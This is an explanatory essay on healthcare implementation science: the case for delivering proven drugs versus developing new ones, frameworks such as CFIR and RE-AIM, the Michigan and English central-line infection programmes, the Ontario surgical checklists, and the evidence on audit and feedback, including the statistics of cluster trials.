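Suppose a disease would kill N people a year, a drug cuts the risk of death by a fraction r, and a fraction p of eligible patients receive it. The drug then prevents N × r × p deaths. Giving it to every eligible patient would prevent N × r. A new drug with a larger risk reduction, R, that reaches the same share of patients would prevent N × R × p. It would prevent more deaths than full delivery of the old drug only if R is greater than r/p. With a 20% risk reduction and 80% reach, R must exceed 25%. At 60% reach, it must exceed 33%. If reach is lower than the old drug's risk reduction, r/p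 exceeds 100%, so no new drug with the same reach could match full delivery of the old one.

Woolf and Johnson's main example is aspirin for people who have already had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. Aspirin cuts further non-fatal strokes by 23%, and 58% of eligible patients were receiving it or a similar drug. Among 100,000 people who would otherwise have a stroke, that prevents 13,340 strokes, and treating everyone would prevent 23,000. A new drug that reached only 58% of patients would need a risk reduction of 23/58, or about 40%, to prevent as many strokes as giving aspirin to everyone. That would make it 72% more effective than aspirin (Woolf and Johnson print 74%, because they rounded to 40% first). In trials with 22,976 people, two newer drugs were 10% to 12% more effective than aspirin.

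Woolf and Johnson admit that full delivery is unrealistic, but the same algebra gives a more practical target. Raising use of the old drug by 12% of its current reach does as much good as a new drug that is 12% better. For aspirin, that means going from 58% to 65%. This seven-point increase is a far easier target than the 42 points needed for full delivery, but whether it is a better option than the new drug depends on whether anyone knows how to achieve it and what it would cost.

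Statins lower cholesterol, and the older ones cut deaths from coronary heart disease by up to 24% over five years but reached only 33% of eligible patients. A newer statin with the same reach would need to cut deaths by about 73% to save more lives than giving the older ones to every eligible patient. Woolf and Johnson estimated that rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol 26% more than one of the older drugs, would save about 2,000 extra lives per 100,000 expected deaths, while reminders to doctors would save 14,640. Their estimate for reminders is too optimistic. They assumed that reminders would bring statins to 94% of patients everywhere because, in one trial, doctors started or increased treatment in 94% of patients whose charts carried a red notice. But reminders would only have to raise use by about nine percentage points to match rosuvastatin, so they could still save more lives even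 if their effect were much smaller.

The calculation assumes that patients who miss out have the same risk, and would benefit as much, as those who get the drug. This understated the case for delivery of beta blockers, because doctors were withholding them from many of the patients at highest risk. Where doctors treat the sickest patients first, the calculation overstates the case for delivery. It also counts a prescription as a success however poor the rest of the care is, and it leaves out side effects.

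Its largest omission is the cost of changing what doctors do. *When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals* adds this to the cost of the treatment. If a programme costs $1,000 per clinic and gets a drug to 50 more patients at each one, it adds $20 to the cost of treating each of them. The added cost per patient is smaller when the programme is cheap, the clinic is large, the disease is common or the change lasts. A very cost-effective treatment can still be worth promoting with this cost included, but one that was barely worth its price may not be. Woolf and Johnson do compare costs briefly, noting that the $800 million needed to develop one statin would come to $28 for each American who should take one.

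They concede that the choice they present is partly false, since a company's advertising can make patients aware of a condition and so improve delivery. No single decision-maker controls both budgets, and a drug company will not give its research money to clinics. The comparison also covers only one point in time. Aspirin and the early statins were once new drugs, and a society that had always put delivery first would have had fewer treatments to deliver.

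Research spending in the early 2000s was lopsided. The drug industry spent about $32 billion a year on developing drugs, and the US National Institutes of Health had a budget of about $29 billion, while the federal agency chiefly responsible for research on delivering care had about $300 million. Woolf puts health services research at 1.5% of US biomedical research funding in 2002, and that category covers much more than getting proven treatments used. The agency's grants specifically for putting research into practice fell from $7 million in 2000 to $2 million in 2004. These figures are more than twenty years old and show the balance Woolf was objecting to, not today's.

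Laboratory work and drug trials cost more than studies of clinics, so delivery's small share of the money does not prove that the money is in the wrong place. The better test is what the next dollar would achieve in each area. The break-even calculation suggests that in 2005 the next dollar would often have been better spent on delivery, at least for cheap drugs that many eligible patients were not getting.

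### The objection that the path is not a line

All of these schemes put the stages in order, but critics object that research rarely moves that way. Westfall and colleagues drew their map as a two-way road with overlapping stages, because problems in clinics raise new questions for researchers. Khoury and colleagues made a similar point about guidelines, which keep changing as evidence comes in. Beta blockers do not fit neatly into either scheme, since doctors were prescribing them for angina before the large heart attack trial and researchers had to test them again decades later.

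Morris and colleagues accept that the process is messy and iterative, but defend a linear model for measuring delay. Measuring a delay requires a start, an end and some dated events in between, and most findings pass through similar events, such as a grant, an ethics approval, a trial, a publication and a guideline. The defence is sound as long as researchers don't count overlapping stages twice.

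The linear model is less useful for showing where delay can be cut. When stages overlap, as they did in Hanney's history of screening for swollen arteries, finishing one a year sooner may not bring the next forward.

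## Frameworks for planning and testing implementation

When a recommended practice has not become routine, a hospital manager needs to know what is stopping her staff, what might change that, and how to tell whether the change worked. Implementation scientists have written more than 100 frameworks for managers like her and for the researchers who study them. A framework here is a structured list or diagram of things to consider when planning or studying a change. Nilsen (2015), in *Making sense of implementation theories, models and frameworks*, sorted them by aim: guiding the steps of a project, explaining what affects its success, and evaluating the result. The table gives some of the best-known examples.

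| Job | Framework | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| List what helps or hinders | Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) | Innovation, outer setting, inner setting, individuals, implementation process |
| List what helps or hinders | COM-B | Capability, opportunity, motivation |
| Order the steps | Knowledge-to-Action | A cycle from identifying a problem to sustaining the change |
| Order the steps | EPIS | Exploration, preparation, implementation, sustainment |
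| Explain how a practice becomes normal work | Normalization Process Theory | Coherence, cognitive participation, collective action, reflexive monitoring |
| Choose what to measure | RE-AIM | Reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation, maintenance |
| Choose what to measure | Proctor's outcomes | Acceptability, adoption, appropriateness, feasibility, fidelity, cost, penetration, sustainability |

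The CFIR dates from 2009, when its developers merged the overlapping ideas in 19 earlier theories, according to *Implementation science in nutrition practice*. *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) revised it, and it now has 48 items and 19 sub-items in five groups. "Innovation" covers the practice itself, including its evidence, cost and complexity. "Outer setting" covers laws, funding and outside pressure, and "inner setting" covers the hospital or clinic, from staffing levels to culture. The other two groups cover the people involved and how they make the change.

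Beta blockers would have scored well on the CFIR's innovation items because they were cheap and well tested. The guideline and the NCQA's quality measure belong to the outer setting, which in the 2022 version has a separate item for pressure from performance measurement. Doctors' fears of harming frail patients belong to the individuals group.

For individuals, the 2022 version borrows from COM-B, a simpler scheme based partly on what criminal law requires for an act to count as deliberate. A person needs the capability, the opportunity and the motivation to do something, and a lack of each calls for a different remedy. Training may help a nurse who doesn't know how to do a procedure, but it won't help one who has no time for it. The Theoretical Domains Framework covers the same factors in more detail, with 14 domains drawn from 84 ideas in theories of behaviour.

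In the Knowledge-to-Action cycle, a team identifies a problem and the relevant evidence, adapts the evidence to local conditions, assesses the barriers, chooses and carries out ways to overcome them, monitors use of the new practice, evaluates the results and tries to keep the practice going. Teams often use a separate list of barriers for the barrier assessment. EPIS divides the work into four broader phases: exploring options, preparing, implementing and sustaining.

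Normalization Process Theory describes the work people do to make a practice routine. Coherence means that staff understand what is new about the practice and why it is worth doing. Cognitive participation means that they commit to it and draw in colleagues, and collective action means that they have the skills, trust and resources to carry it out. Reflexive monitoring means that they judge how it is going and make changes as a result. If nurses believe in a new way of inserting a tube but the supply cupboard is always out of sterile drapes, the failure is in collective action, and more persuasion won't fix it. Researchers seldom use the whole theory. The review *Supporting translation of research evidence into practice* covered 42 studies that used it in connection with randomised trials and found little use of the theory's 16 finer parts.

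### Why an effective programme can have little effect

RE-AIM is a framework for measuring results, and multiplication shows why its five parts matter. A hypothetical programme for high blood pressure works for 20 of every 100 patients who receive it properly and keep receiving it. The region has 100,000 eligible patients, spread evenly among its clinics.

| Stage | Share | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
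| Adoption: the patient's clinic takes up the programme | 40% | 40,000 |
| Reach: the clinic enrols the patient | 50% | 20,000 |
| Implementation: staff deliver it as designed | 60% | 12,000 |
| Maintenance: it is still running a year later | 50% | 6,000 |
| Effectiveness: the patient benefits | 20% | 1,200 |

None of the shares is disastrously low, but the programme helps 1,200 people where full delivery would help 20,000. Even if each of the first four shares were 80%, only 41% of patients would get lasting treatment. Improving the programme so that it works for 25 patients in 100 would raise the total to 1,500, whereas doubling adoption would raise it to 2,400. Doubling any of the shares would have the same effect, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easiest to raise.

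The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that patients who get a partial or short-lived version of the programme gain nothing. But if the clinics that adopt first are the ones whose patients were already doing well, the programme will help fewer people than the table implies.

Proctor's eight outcomes overlap with RE-AIM's but measure only how well the implementation went, not patients' health. This lets researchers distinguish a treatment that doesn't work from one that patients never properly received.

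### Strategies and the trials that test them

An implementation strategy is something people do to get a practice used. For example, giving patients propranolol is a practice, and sending doctors reminders to prescribe it is a strategy. The most widely used catalogue, Expert Recommendations for Implementing Change (ERIC), lists 73 strategies, such as training staff, preparing local champions and changing record systems.

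Anyone who wants to copy a strategy needs more than its label from the catalogue, since "training" might mean an hour's lecture or a week's course. Proctor and colleagues proposed that researchers report who acts, what they do, whom they target, when, in what dose, which outcome they hope to change and why the strategy should work. *Cross‐Cutting Implementation Strategies to Integrate Hypertension Care Into HIV Care in Africa* (Aifah, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) applied this to six trials that added blood pressure care to HIV clinics. All six used training, coaching, and audit and feedback (measuring clinicians' practice and showing them the result).

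Training varied a great deal between countries. Staff had a five-day course and a two-day refresher in Zambia, three days at the start in Mozambique, and monthly sessions in South Africa. Research teams led the training in some countries and shared that work with health ministry staff in others. The training entries for Botswana and Uganda don't state the dose, and the one for Mozambique doesn't explain why the training should work. If the trials get different results, it will be hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the strategy and how much from the country.

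All six are hybrid trials, which study a treatment and its implementation together. Researchers used to establish that a treatment worked before they studied how to get it used, which added years. In 2012 Geoffrey Curran and colleagues described three hybrid designs. Type 1 mainly tests the treatment while collecting information on what would help or hinder its use. Type 2 tests both the treatment and a strategy for getting it used. Type 3 mainly tests the strategy while also tracking patients' health. In the 1990s, a type 3 design would have suited a trial of reminders to prescribe beta blockers.

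A hybrid trial can save time and makes a disappointing result easier to interpret. If patients don't improve and only a third of them received the treatment, the treatment may still be good. But poor delivery weakens the test of the treatment, so a type 2 trial with a bad strategy may fail to answer either question. Choosing a type 3 trial too early can also put patients at risk, because researchers would be encouraging wide use of an unproven treatment.

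### Michigan and its English repeat

One of the best-known implementation projects reduced infections from central lines in Michigan. A central line is a tube that staff insert into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood through it, and the risk depends heavily on how staff insert and look after the line.

Peter Pronovost and colleagues promoted five practices to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters: washing hands, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, preferring a vein under the collarbone, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. They reported the results in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006). Of the 108 intensive care units that agreed to take part, 103 supplied data. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per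 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

A median of zero is weak evidence that most units had eliminated infections, because the average unit had only about 570 catheter-days in a quarter. At the final mean rate, such a unit would expect 0.8 infections in that time, so nearly half of such units would record none by chance. The fall in the mean is better evidence of improvement, but the study had no comparison group and the hospitals reported their own infections.

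Later studies with comparison groups suggest that the effect was at least partly real. One found that in-hospital deaths fell at 95 participating hospitals relative to 364 others nearby, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. A randomised trial outside Michigan found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

Press accounts credited a simple checklist. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, called this a myth and warned that hospitals would copy the paper form without whatever had made it work. They offered six explanations:

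- Units felt pressure to join and to conform because others had.
- Regular contact between units turned good practice into a shared norm.
- Leaders presented the infections as a problem that the profession could solve, not as an unavoidable hazard of intensive care.
- Several activities, of which the checklist was one, changed the culture of the units.
- Staff knew that their infection rates would be visible.
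- Leaders mostly persuaded, but occasionally threatened units that lagged behind.

This account is plausible but untested. Nobody had studied the units while the programme was running, and the five authors built the explanation afterwards from the programme leaders' experience and general social science. Two of them, including Pronovost, had led the programme.

*Matching Michigan* soon provided a test in England. It ran from 2009 to 2011 and recruited nearly every adult intensive care unit in the country. For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. The table sorts the main differences between the two programmes into the CFIR's five groups.

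| CFIR group | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Five practices on a checklist that was new to the units | Much the same practices, already government policy since 2007 |
| Outer setting | A university and the state hospital association led it | A government agency led it, after years of mandatory infection reporting |
| Inner setting | Nobody studied the units at the time | Units differed widely in their data systems and past improvement work |
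| Individuals | Each team had a senior manager, an infection specialist, a doctor and a nurse | Some units sent large, keen teams to training and others sent one or two people, some of them reluctant |
| Implementation process | Six weeks of weekly calls, then statewide workshops every six months | Two training events for each group of units, and poorly attended webinars |

*Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* is the source for the make-up of the Michigan teams.

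Bion, Richardson and colleagues reported in *'Matching Michigan'* that the English infection rate also fell, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group of adult units to 1.48 across all adult units, close to Michigan's 1.4. But the units had joined in four groups at different times, so the researchers could compare units in the programme with units still waiting to join, and infections fell as fast in the waiting units. Infections caught before patients reached intensive care, where the programme did not operate, also fell. The decline did not speed up after training.

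So English hospitals probably improved, mostly for reasons other than the programme. Of the 17 participating units that Dixon-Woods's team observed, one transformed its practice, five strengthened work they had already started and 11 changed little. Some staff saw the programme as one more government order, and one consultant complained that "it was dumped on top of us from above". The programme's timing may have mattered more than this resentment, because it is hard to show a gain from promoting practices that the health department had already been promoting for two years.

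The Michigan study had no groups that started later, so it could not have detected a trend like the one in England, and such a trend may explain some of the fall it reported. The main reason to think the programme adds something is that it succeeded in a randomised trial elsewhere. It may add most in units that have not already been pressed hard to improve.

Measurement was another weakness in England. Units chose how to collect their data, and they varied widely in how often they took blood samples to look for infection. A unit that tests less will find fewer infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* links these inconsistencies to the creation in 2011 of a national programme to standardise infection monitoring.

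### Surgical checklists in Ontario

In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a different checklist, with 19 points for surgical teams to check around an operation. In the study that made it famous, deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Hospitals around the world adopted the list quickly, and a policy in Ontario pushed every hospital there to adopt it.

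In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues (2014) asked each hospital when it had started using a checklist, then compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after. They found no improvement. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rate before the checklists as 0.71% and reports no difference afterwards when adjusted for patients' risk. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

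Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results. Each period in Ontario included more than 100,000 operations and over 700 deaths, so a halving of the death rate would have been unmistakable, though a fall of a few percent could have gone unnoticed. Ontario's patients also started with less than half the death rate of those in the 2009 study, which left less room to improve.

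The surgeon and patient safety researcher Lucian Leape thought that many Ontario teams were not really using the checklist. In his editorial on the study, cited in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, he doubted hospitals' reports of near-perfect compliance. Ticking every box takes less effort than stopping to talk through the operation, and three months is a short time to change how a surgical team works. The objection is reasonable, but it could be used to explain away the failure of any checklist. Someone would have had to watch the operations to find out whether it was right, as researchers did on the English wards.

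Ontario provides only thin evidence about mandates, though it is often cited as a lesson about them. The province had no comparison group of hospitals that adopted the list voluntarily. The 2009 figures also came from a before-and-after comparison, so general improvement in surgery may have inflated them. The Ontario study does provide good evidence that adoption is a poor stand-in for benefit, since the province's hospitals had almost completely adopted the list on paper.

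### Does using a framework improve results?

*Prospective application of theoretical implementation frameworks to improve health care in hospitals* (Barnden, Snowdon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed hospital studies that had used a framework to guide a change and had measured what happened to care. It found 25, which used 11 frameworks between them. Nearly all reported improvement, but only two were randomised trials, and 21 compared care before and after the change with no comparison group. Such a study can easily mistake a general trend for an effect, as England's experience shows.

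Studies that used a framework listing barriers seemed to get better results than those that used one ordering the steps, and there was some evidence that combining the two might help. Results varied so much between studies that Barnden and colleagues could not recommend any framework or type of framework. They also suspected that failed projects had gone unpublished.

Because all 25 studies used a framework, the review could not show that the teams would have done worse without one, even if every project had succeeded. A proper test would give some hospitals a strategy designed with a framework and others a strategy of similar intensity that a competent team designed without one.

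The nearest evidence concerns tailoring, which means identifying the barriers in a particular place and choosing strategies to match. A 2015 review of randomised trials by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research, concluded that tailored strategies can improve professional practice, but that the effect varies and tends to be small to moderate. It did not establish the best way to identify barriers or match strategies to them. This modestly supports the idea behind the CFIR and similar lists, but it doesn't show that a team needs 48 items to identify its barriers.

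Most projects don't use a framework. *Trends in guideline implementation* found that 25 of 118 studies used one, and *Implementation of diabetes prevention programs into clinical practice and community settings* found that 79% of the studies it covered did not. Teams that use frameworks probably differ from other teams in expertise and funding, so comparing their results would not be a fair test of whether frameworks help.

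### The field's criticism of itself

Many of the strongest criticisms of frameworks come from the people who use them. Barnden and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which 223 implementation scientists named over 100 theories and frameworks. The researchers who ran the survey described the choice among them as often haphazard. None of the 25 hospital studies gave a reason for its choice of framework. Barnden and colleagues think new frameworks are redundant unless their developers can identify a gap in the existing ones.

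Damschroder and colleagues' survey of CFIR users found similar frustration. Of those who answered, 58% thought the framework was wholly or partly more complicated than necessary, and only 16% thought people outside research would find it easy to use. One wrote that "the more I use it the more difficult and uninterpretable I find it". About two-thirds considered it useful for designing strategies, but only a third had used it for that. Most had used it to collect and analyse data.

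Damschroder's team quoted another user, who replied that implementation research is hard and the CFIR gets the blame. This has some merit, since the users who complained about length also asked for additions, and the revised version is longer. The developers recommend choosing a subset of items for each project. For a busy clinic, COM-B's three questions are probably a better place to start.

It is less excusable that users rarely report whether a framework helped. Papers have cited the CFIR more than 10,000 times, according to *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide*. Yet when Damschroder's team searched for articles with the CFIR in the title or abstract, only 59 of 376 contained any comment on the framework itself. Neta and colleagues found a similar problem in US National Cancer Institute grants from 2000 to 2012. RE-AIM appeared in 34% of them, but it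 was unclear how the frameworks researchers named had influenced what they planned to measure.

Brownson and colleagues argue more broadly that implementation scientists can produce papers and grants without making much difference to anybody's health. They blame the incentives, because universities promote researchers for publishing and rarely reward them for getting a practice used. Their remedies include changing promotion criteria, involving the eventual users from the start and requiring funded projects to plan how they will spread their findings.

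Brownson and colleagues also present cases where they think the field did make a difference. Patients with HIV in many countries used to wait weeks for treatment while clinics counselled them or ran tests. Studies published in 2015 and 2016 showed that clinics could start treatment quickly and how they might reorganise to do it. The World Health Organization recommended rapid treatment in July 2017, and by 2018 most patients in the African countries with the most HIV were starting within days of diagnosis. Practice changed impressively fast compared with the delays in earlier sections. But trials had also shown that early treatment benefited patients, and Brownson and colleagues accept that nobody can credit the change to implementation science alone.

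Some organisations outside universities now use the field's tools. *Development of an implementation science informed "Test Evidence Transition" program to improve cancer outcomes* describes how the charity Cancer Research UK matched ERIC strategies to the barriers it expected in a programme to improve cancer diagnosis. Where hospital managers might not support a project, for example, the charity planned to involve executive boards and opinion leaders (clinicians whom local colleagues trust and follow). It found that capable hospital teams often didn't know any academics who could help them design an evaluation, so for the second phase it let teams apply without an academic partner and supplied the experts itself. This is a practical answer to the complaint about reach, but the article reports no results for patients.

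Funding will limit how far researchers can answer these criticisms. The US National Institutes of Health spent about 1.75% of its budget on dissemination and implementation research in fiscal year 2023. In November 2025, Brownson and colleagues expected that funding to fall in the following years because of significant cuts to the agency's budget, while funders in the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe had been moving towards such work. The effect on published research will take time to appear. For example, the six African trials won their US funding in 2020, and the paper comparing their strategies came out in October 2026.

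## Audit and feedback

All six of the African trials used audit and feedback, which can show clinicians shortfalls they had not noticed. A doctor who forgets a drug for one patient in three may not know it, because clinicians are poor judges of their own performance. The method assumes that somebody can measure the care accurately and quickly, and that clinicians who learn of a shortfall will want to fix it, but either assumption can be wrong.

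### The loop, step by step

An audit begins with an indicator, a measurable feature of care such as the share of heart attack patients who leave hospital with a beta blocker. Auditors can measure only what the records contain. Ivers and Foy (2025) warn in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* that clinicians may come to place less value on parts of care that aren't measured, such as compassion. Long lists of indicators overwhelm people, and an indicator already at 98% leaves little room for improvement.

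Clinicians also need control over what the indicator measures. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire that combined quarterly feedback with outreach visits and computer support. High-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, but the package did not improve diabetes control, which depends on patients as well as doctors.

The next step is to extract the data. Reading charts by hand can reveal why a doctor withheld a drug, though it takes time. Billing and electronic records are much quicker to use but often omit the reason. Clinicians who receive disappointing figures tend to reply that their patients are different or that the data are inadequate, and sometimes they are right. For example, feedback meant to reduce opioid prescribing could harm people with sickle cell disease, whose pain doctors already undertreat.

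If auditors compare doctors' figures with the average, roughly half the doctors will see no reason to change. Comparing them with the best-performing quarter gives nearly all of them something to aim for, provided they believe those top doctors treat similar patients.

Feedback reports often arrive late or go unread. *Effectiveness of Enhanced Performance Feedback on Appropriate Use of Blood Transfusions* (Stanworth, Walwyn and colleagues, 2022) describes a national audit whose standard reports ran to about 50 pages and often appeared a year or more after data collection. The reports went to each hospital's transfusion team, which had to pass the findings on to the doctors who ordered the blood. About one team in five never downloaded its report, although the hospitals had collected the data themselves. *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care*,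 a 2026 pilot, found that most of the practice staff interviewed had not studied their reports.

A doctor who reads that she is in the bottom quarter still has to work out what to do differently. The West Yorkshire programme helped by supplying suggested actions, planning templates and a search tool that found the patients who needed a review. But when Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014) analysed 62 trials in *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, they found that 61% gave clinicians neither an explicit goal nor an action plan.

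The last step is to measure again, which shows whether anything changed and starts the next round. In 47% of those 62 trials, clinicians received feedback only once. When measurement is repeated, people may improve the number without improving the care. Ivers and Foy cite a study in which doctors who perform endoscopies gamed their figures to appear to meet targets. Few programmes track a second measure that would reveal such problems.

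### How much practice changes

Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, which Ivers and colleagues updated in 2025, covers 292 randomised trials. In 177 of them, the reviewers could compare clinicians who received feedback with clinicians who did not on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient got the recommended drug. Across 558 of these outcomes, the median absolute improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.0 and 8.6. When the reviewers pooled the same trials, the mean improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

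Both numbers are now cited as the effect of audit and feedback. *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026), from EMPHN, a health network in Melbourne, gives 6.2. *Methods used to design audit and feedback interventions to change clinical practice* (Gallardo-Aviles, García-Lirola and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.7.

The median and the pooled mean differ partly because a few programmes do very well. If five programmes raise the use of a practice by 0, 1, 3, 7 and 20 points, the median is 3 and the mean is 6.2. The two also weight the evidence differently. The median counts every outcome equally, so a trial that tracked 20 practices counts 20 times. The pooled mean adjusts for several outcomes coming from the same trial and gives more weight to more informative trials.

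The median and the spread are the best guide for a hospital manager who wants to know what will probably happen to one practice. Half of the targeted practices improved by 2.7 points or less, and about a quarter did not improve at all. The mean is more useful to a health ministry planning dozens of programmes, because the ministry cares about the total improvement, and occasional large successes make up for many small disappointments. The interval of 4.1 to 8.2 describes the uncertainty about the mean, and individual programmes often fall outside it.

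The reviewers also expressed the pooled result as an odds ratio of 1.47, which means feedback multiplied the odds of receiving recommended care (the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it) by that amount. This would raise the share of patients receiving a treatment from 50% to about 60%, but only from 90% to 93%.

These gains can't be credited to feedback alone. Of the arms in the review, 56% also included education for clinicians and 15% included reminders, and programmes with more such additions had larger effects. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderately certain and judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

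The median effect has fallen with each edition of the review, from 7 points in 2003 to 5 in 2006, about 4 in 2012 and 2.7 now. The latest figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, so the fall doesn't show that the method is becoming less effective. The 2012 analysis took one main result from each trial, while the latest includes every practice that a trial targeted, and researchers probably choose main outcomes that they expect to improve. Ivers and Foy report that effects in trials have, if anything, grown slightly over the past decade.

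The effect of feedback also depends on the behavior it targets. In Xu, Brown and colleagues' *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, feedback cut the total volume of antibiotics by 11% and unnecessary prescriptions by 23%, though the trials varied enormously. These are relative reductions, so they can't be compared directly with the 2.7 and 6.2 points. The evidence is weaker for low-value care in general. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* found that feedback may slightly reduce its use.

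### Why 1,000 patients can count as 290

Feedback trials usually randomize whole clinics because colleagues talk to each other and share habits. This makes the trials harder to analyse because patients at one clinic see the same few doctors. If the first ten patients all got the recommended drug, the eleventh probably did too and adds little information.

The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance. It is the share of all the variation in an outcome that lies between clinics. At zero, knowing a patient's clinic is no help in predicting her care, and at one, all patients at a clinic get the same care. Statisticians use it to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks a sample:

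design effect = 1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

Suppose a trial has 20 clinics with 50 patients each, and the correlation between patients in the same clinic is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 patients provide about as much statistical information as 290 independent patients.

If ten of these clinics receive feedback and about half of all patients get the recommended care, the margin of error is about 11.5 points either way, so the trial would usually miss a true gain of 6.2 points. An analysis that ignores clustering would put the margin at about 6 points and too often mistake chance differences for real ones.

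Adding patients at the same clinics hardly improves the trial's precision. With 500 patients at each of the 20 clinics, the trial would have 10,000 patients but only as much statistical information as about 385 independent patients would provide. Spreading the original 1,000 patients across 100 clinics would provide as much information as about 690 independent patients.

### Which kinds of feedback work better

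The Cochrane review used meta-regression, which looks across trials for features associated with larger effects. Feedback changed practice more when it gave clinicians data on their own work instead of their team's, compared them with top performers or a benchmark, and came with an action plan. It also worked better when it involved a local champion the recipients already knew, when it was delivered in conversation as well as on paper, and when someone helped clinicians respond to it. Gains were larger where performance started low. Neither the number of indicators nor comparison with the average of all peers made a detectable difference.

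Unexpectedly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Theory predicts larger ones, because a busy doctor can dismiss one report more easily than a series showing the same gap. The 2014 analysis had also found larger effects with repeated feedback, with improvements of about 28 points for feedback as often as weekly and about 7 for one-off feedback, although only five comparisons involved frequent feedback.

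Neither result establishes the effect of repeating feedback, because trials were not randomly assigned to repeat it. Those that did may have differed in other ways, such as addressing more stubborn problems or sending impersonal reports because monthly visits would have cost too much. The same caution applies to the encouraging findings. A hospital that can supply a trusted champion may also be better managed, which could explain some of the champion's apparent effect.

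Head-to-head trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning clinicians to different versions of feedback. The trials in the Cochrane review support far fewer features than the meta-regression did. They favor comparing clinicians with peers over giving no comparison, and they favor designs that help clinicians identify the most important problems and act on them. Even a head-to-head trial can be hard to interpret if the versions differ in several ways. In a trial in eight Kenyan district hospitals, one group received written feedback and the other received face-to-face feedback along with more support and supervision. Adequate fluid prescriptions for severely dehydrated children reached 67% in the second group and 41% in the first, but the effect of the conversations can't be separated from that of the extra support and supervision.

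### Stagnation and implementation laboratories

Most trials have compared feedback with no feedback, and the 2014 analysis argued that researchers kept running such trials long after they had the answer. Ivers and colleagues recalculated the median effect as each trial appeared and judged that it had become stable by 2003, after 51 comparisons from 30 trials. Another 32 trials then added 47 comparisons. The median was 5.7 points in 2003, dipped to 3.5, and ended at 4.4, so it was a little less stable than they judged. But the conclusion that feedback has a modest average effect did not change.

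The later trials also made little use of the methods that earlier trials had suggested. Only six of the 32 had a supervisor or respected colleague deliver the feedback, and none combined explicit goals with action plans. Ivers and colleagues questioned whether it was still ethical to give some clinicians no feedback in trials on common conditions in ordinary settings, given the evidence that feedback helps.

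Repeating some trials is worthwhile, because an effect found in Canadian family practice may not hold elsewhere. Only 26 of the 292 trials in the Cochrane review took place in low- or middle-income countries. *Reinvigorating stagnant science* (Grimshaw, Ivers and colleagues, 2019) accepts trials that compare feedback with no feedback where there is good reason to expect a different result, but recommends that most new trials compare versions of feedback.

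Such trials have to be very large. Grimshaw and colleagues give the example of raising the effect from 4 points to 6 by changing the comparison that clinicians see. With 50 patients per clinic, a correlation of 0.05 and about half of patients receiving the recommended care, a trial would need more than 1,300 clinics to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few research teams could recruit that many for one project.

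Their remedy is the implementation laboratory, a partnership between researchers and an organisation that already sends feedback to hundreds of clinics. The organisation randomly assigns some recipients to its current report and others to a revised one. If the revised report works better, it becomes the standard, and the next trial tests a further change against it. Each trial costs relatively little because the organisation already collects the data and sends the reports. The organisation could instead change the report and see whether care improves, but *Embedded trials within national clinical audit programmes* points out that the gains will probably be small, and other changes in the health service can hide them or be mistaken for them.

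In a Scottish trial run under the health service's education body, researchers randomly assigned all 795 dental practices to receive different kinds of feedback on their antibiotic prescribing or none. Feedback reduced prescriptions by 6%. Adding advice on what to do and a comparison with the region reduced them further, but three rounds of feedback were no better than two. The trial is better evidence on repetition than either meta-regression, although it compared only two rounds with three.

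Stanworth's team ran two trials within a blood transfusion audit, one on surgery and the other on patients with blood disorders, each with about 135 hospital transfusion teams. Some teams received shorter reports, the briefest at most six pages, with explicit recommendations. Some received an online toolkit and a phone call to help them respond. In the surgical trial, 17.6% of patients at hospitals with the shorter reports received only appropriate transfusions, against 18.4% at hospitals with the standard ones. In the other trial the figures were 71.4% and 74.4%. The toolkit and phone call did not improve the results either.

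Clustering makes these results less conclusive than they look. Stanworth and colleagues planned for 45 patients per hospital team in the surgical trial but got about 20, and 23 of the 135 teams dropped out. At the within-team correlation of 0.05 that they assumed, the 6,840 patients they wanted would have been equivalent to about 2,140 independent ones, and the 2,222 they had at follow-up were equivalent to about 1,140. The confidence intervals still make the 6-point gain they were looking for unlikely. But in three of the four comparisons, the intervals are compatible with a gain of 2 or 3 points, which is about what an implementation laboratory can expect from one change.

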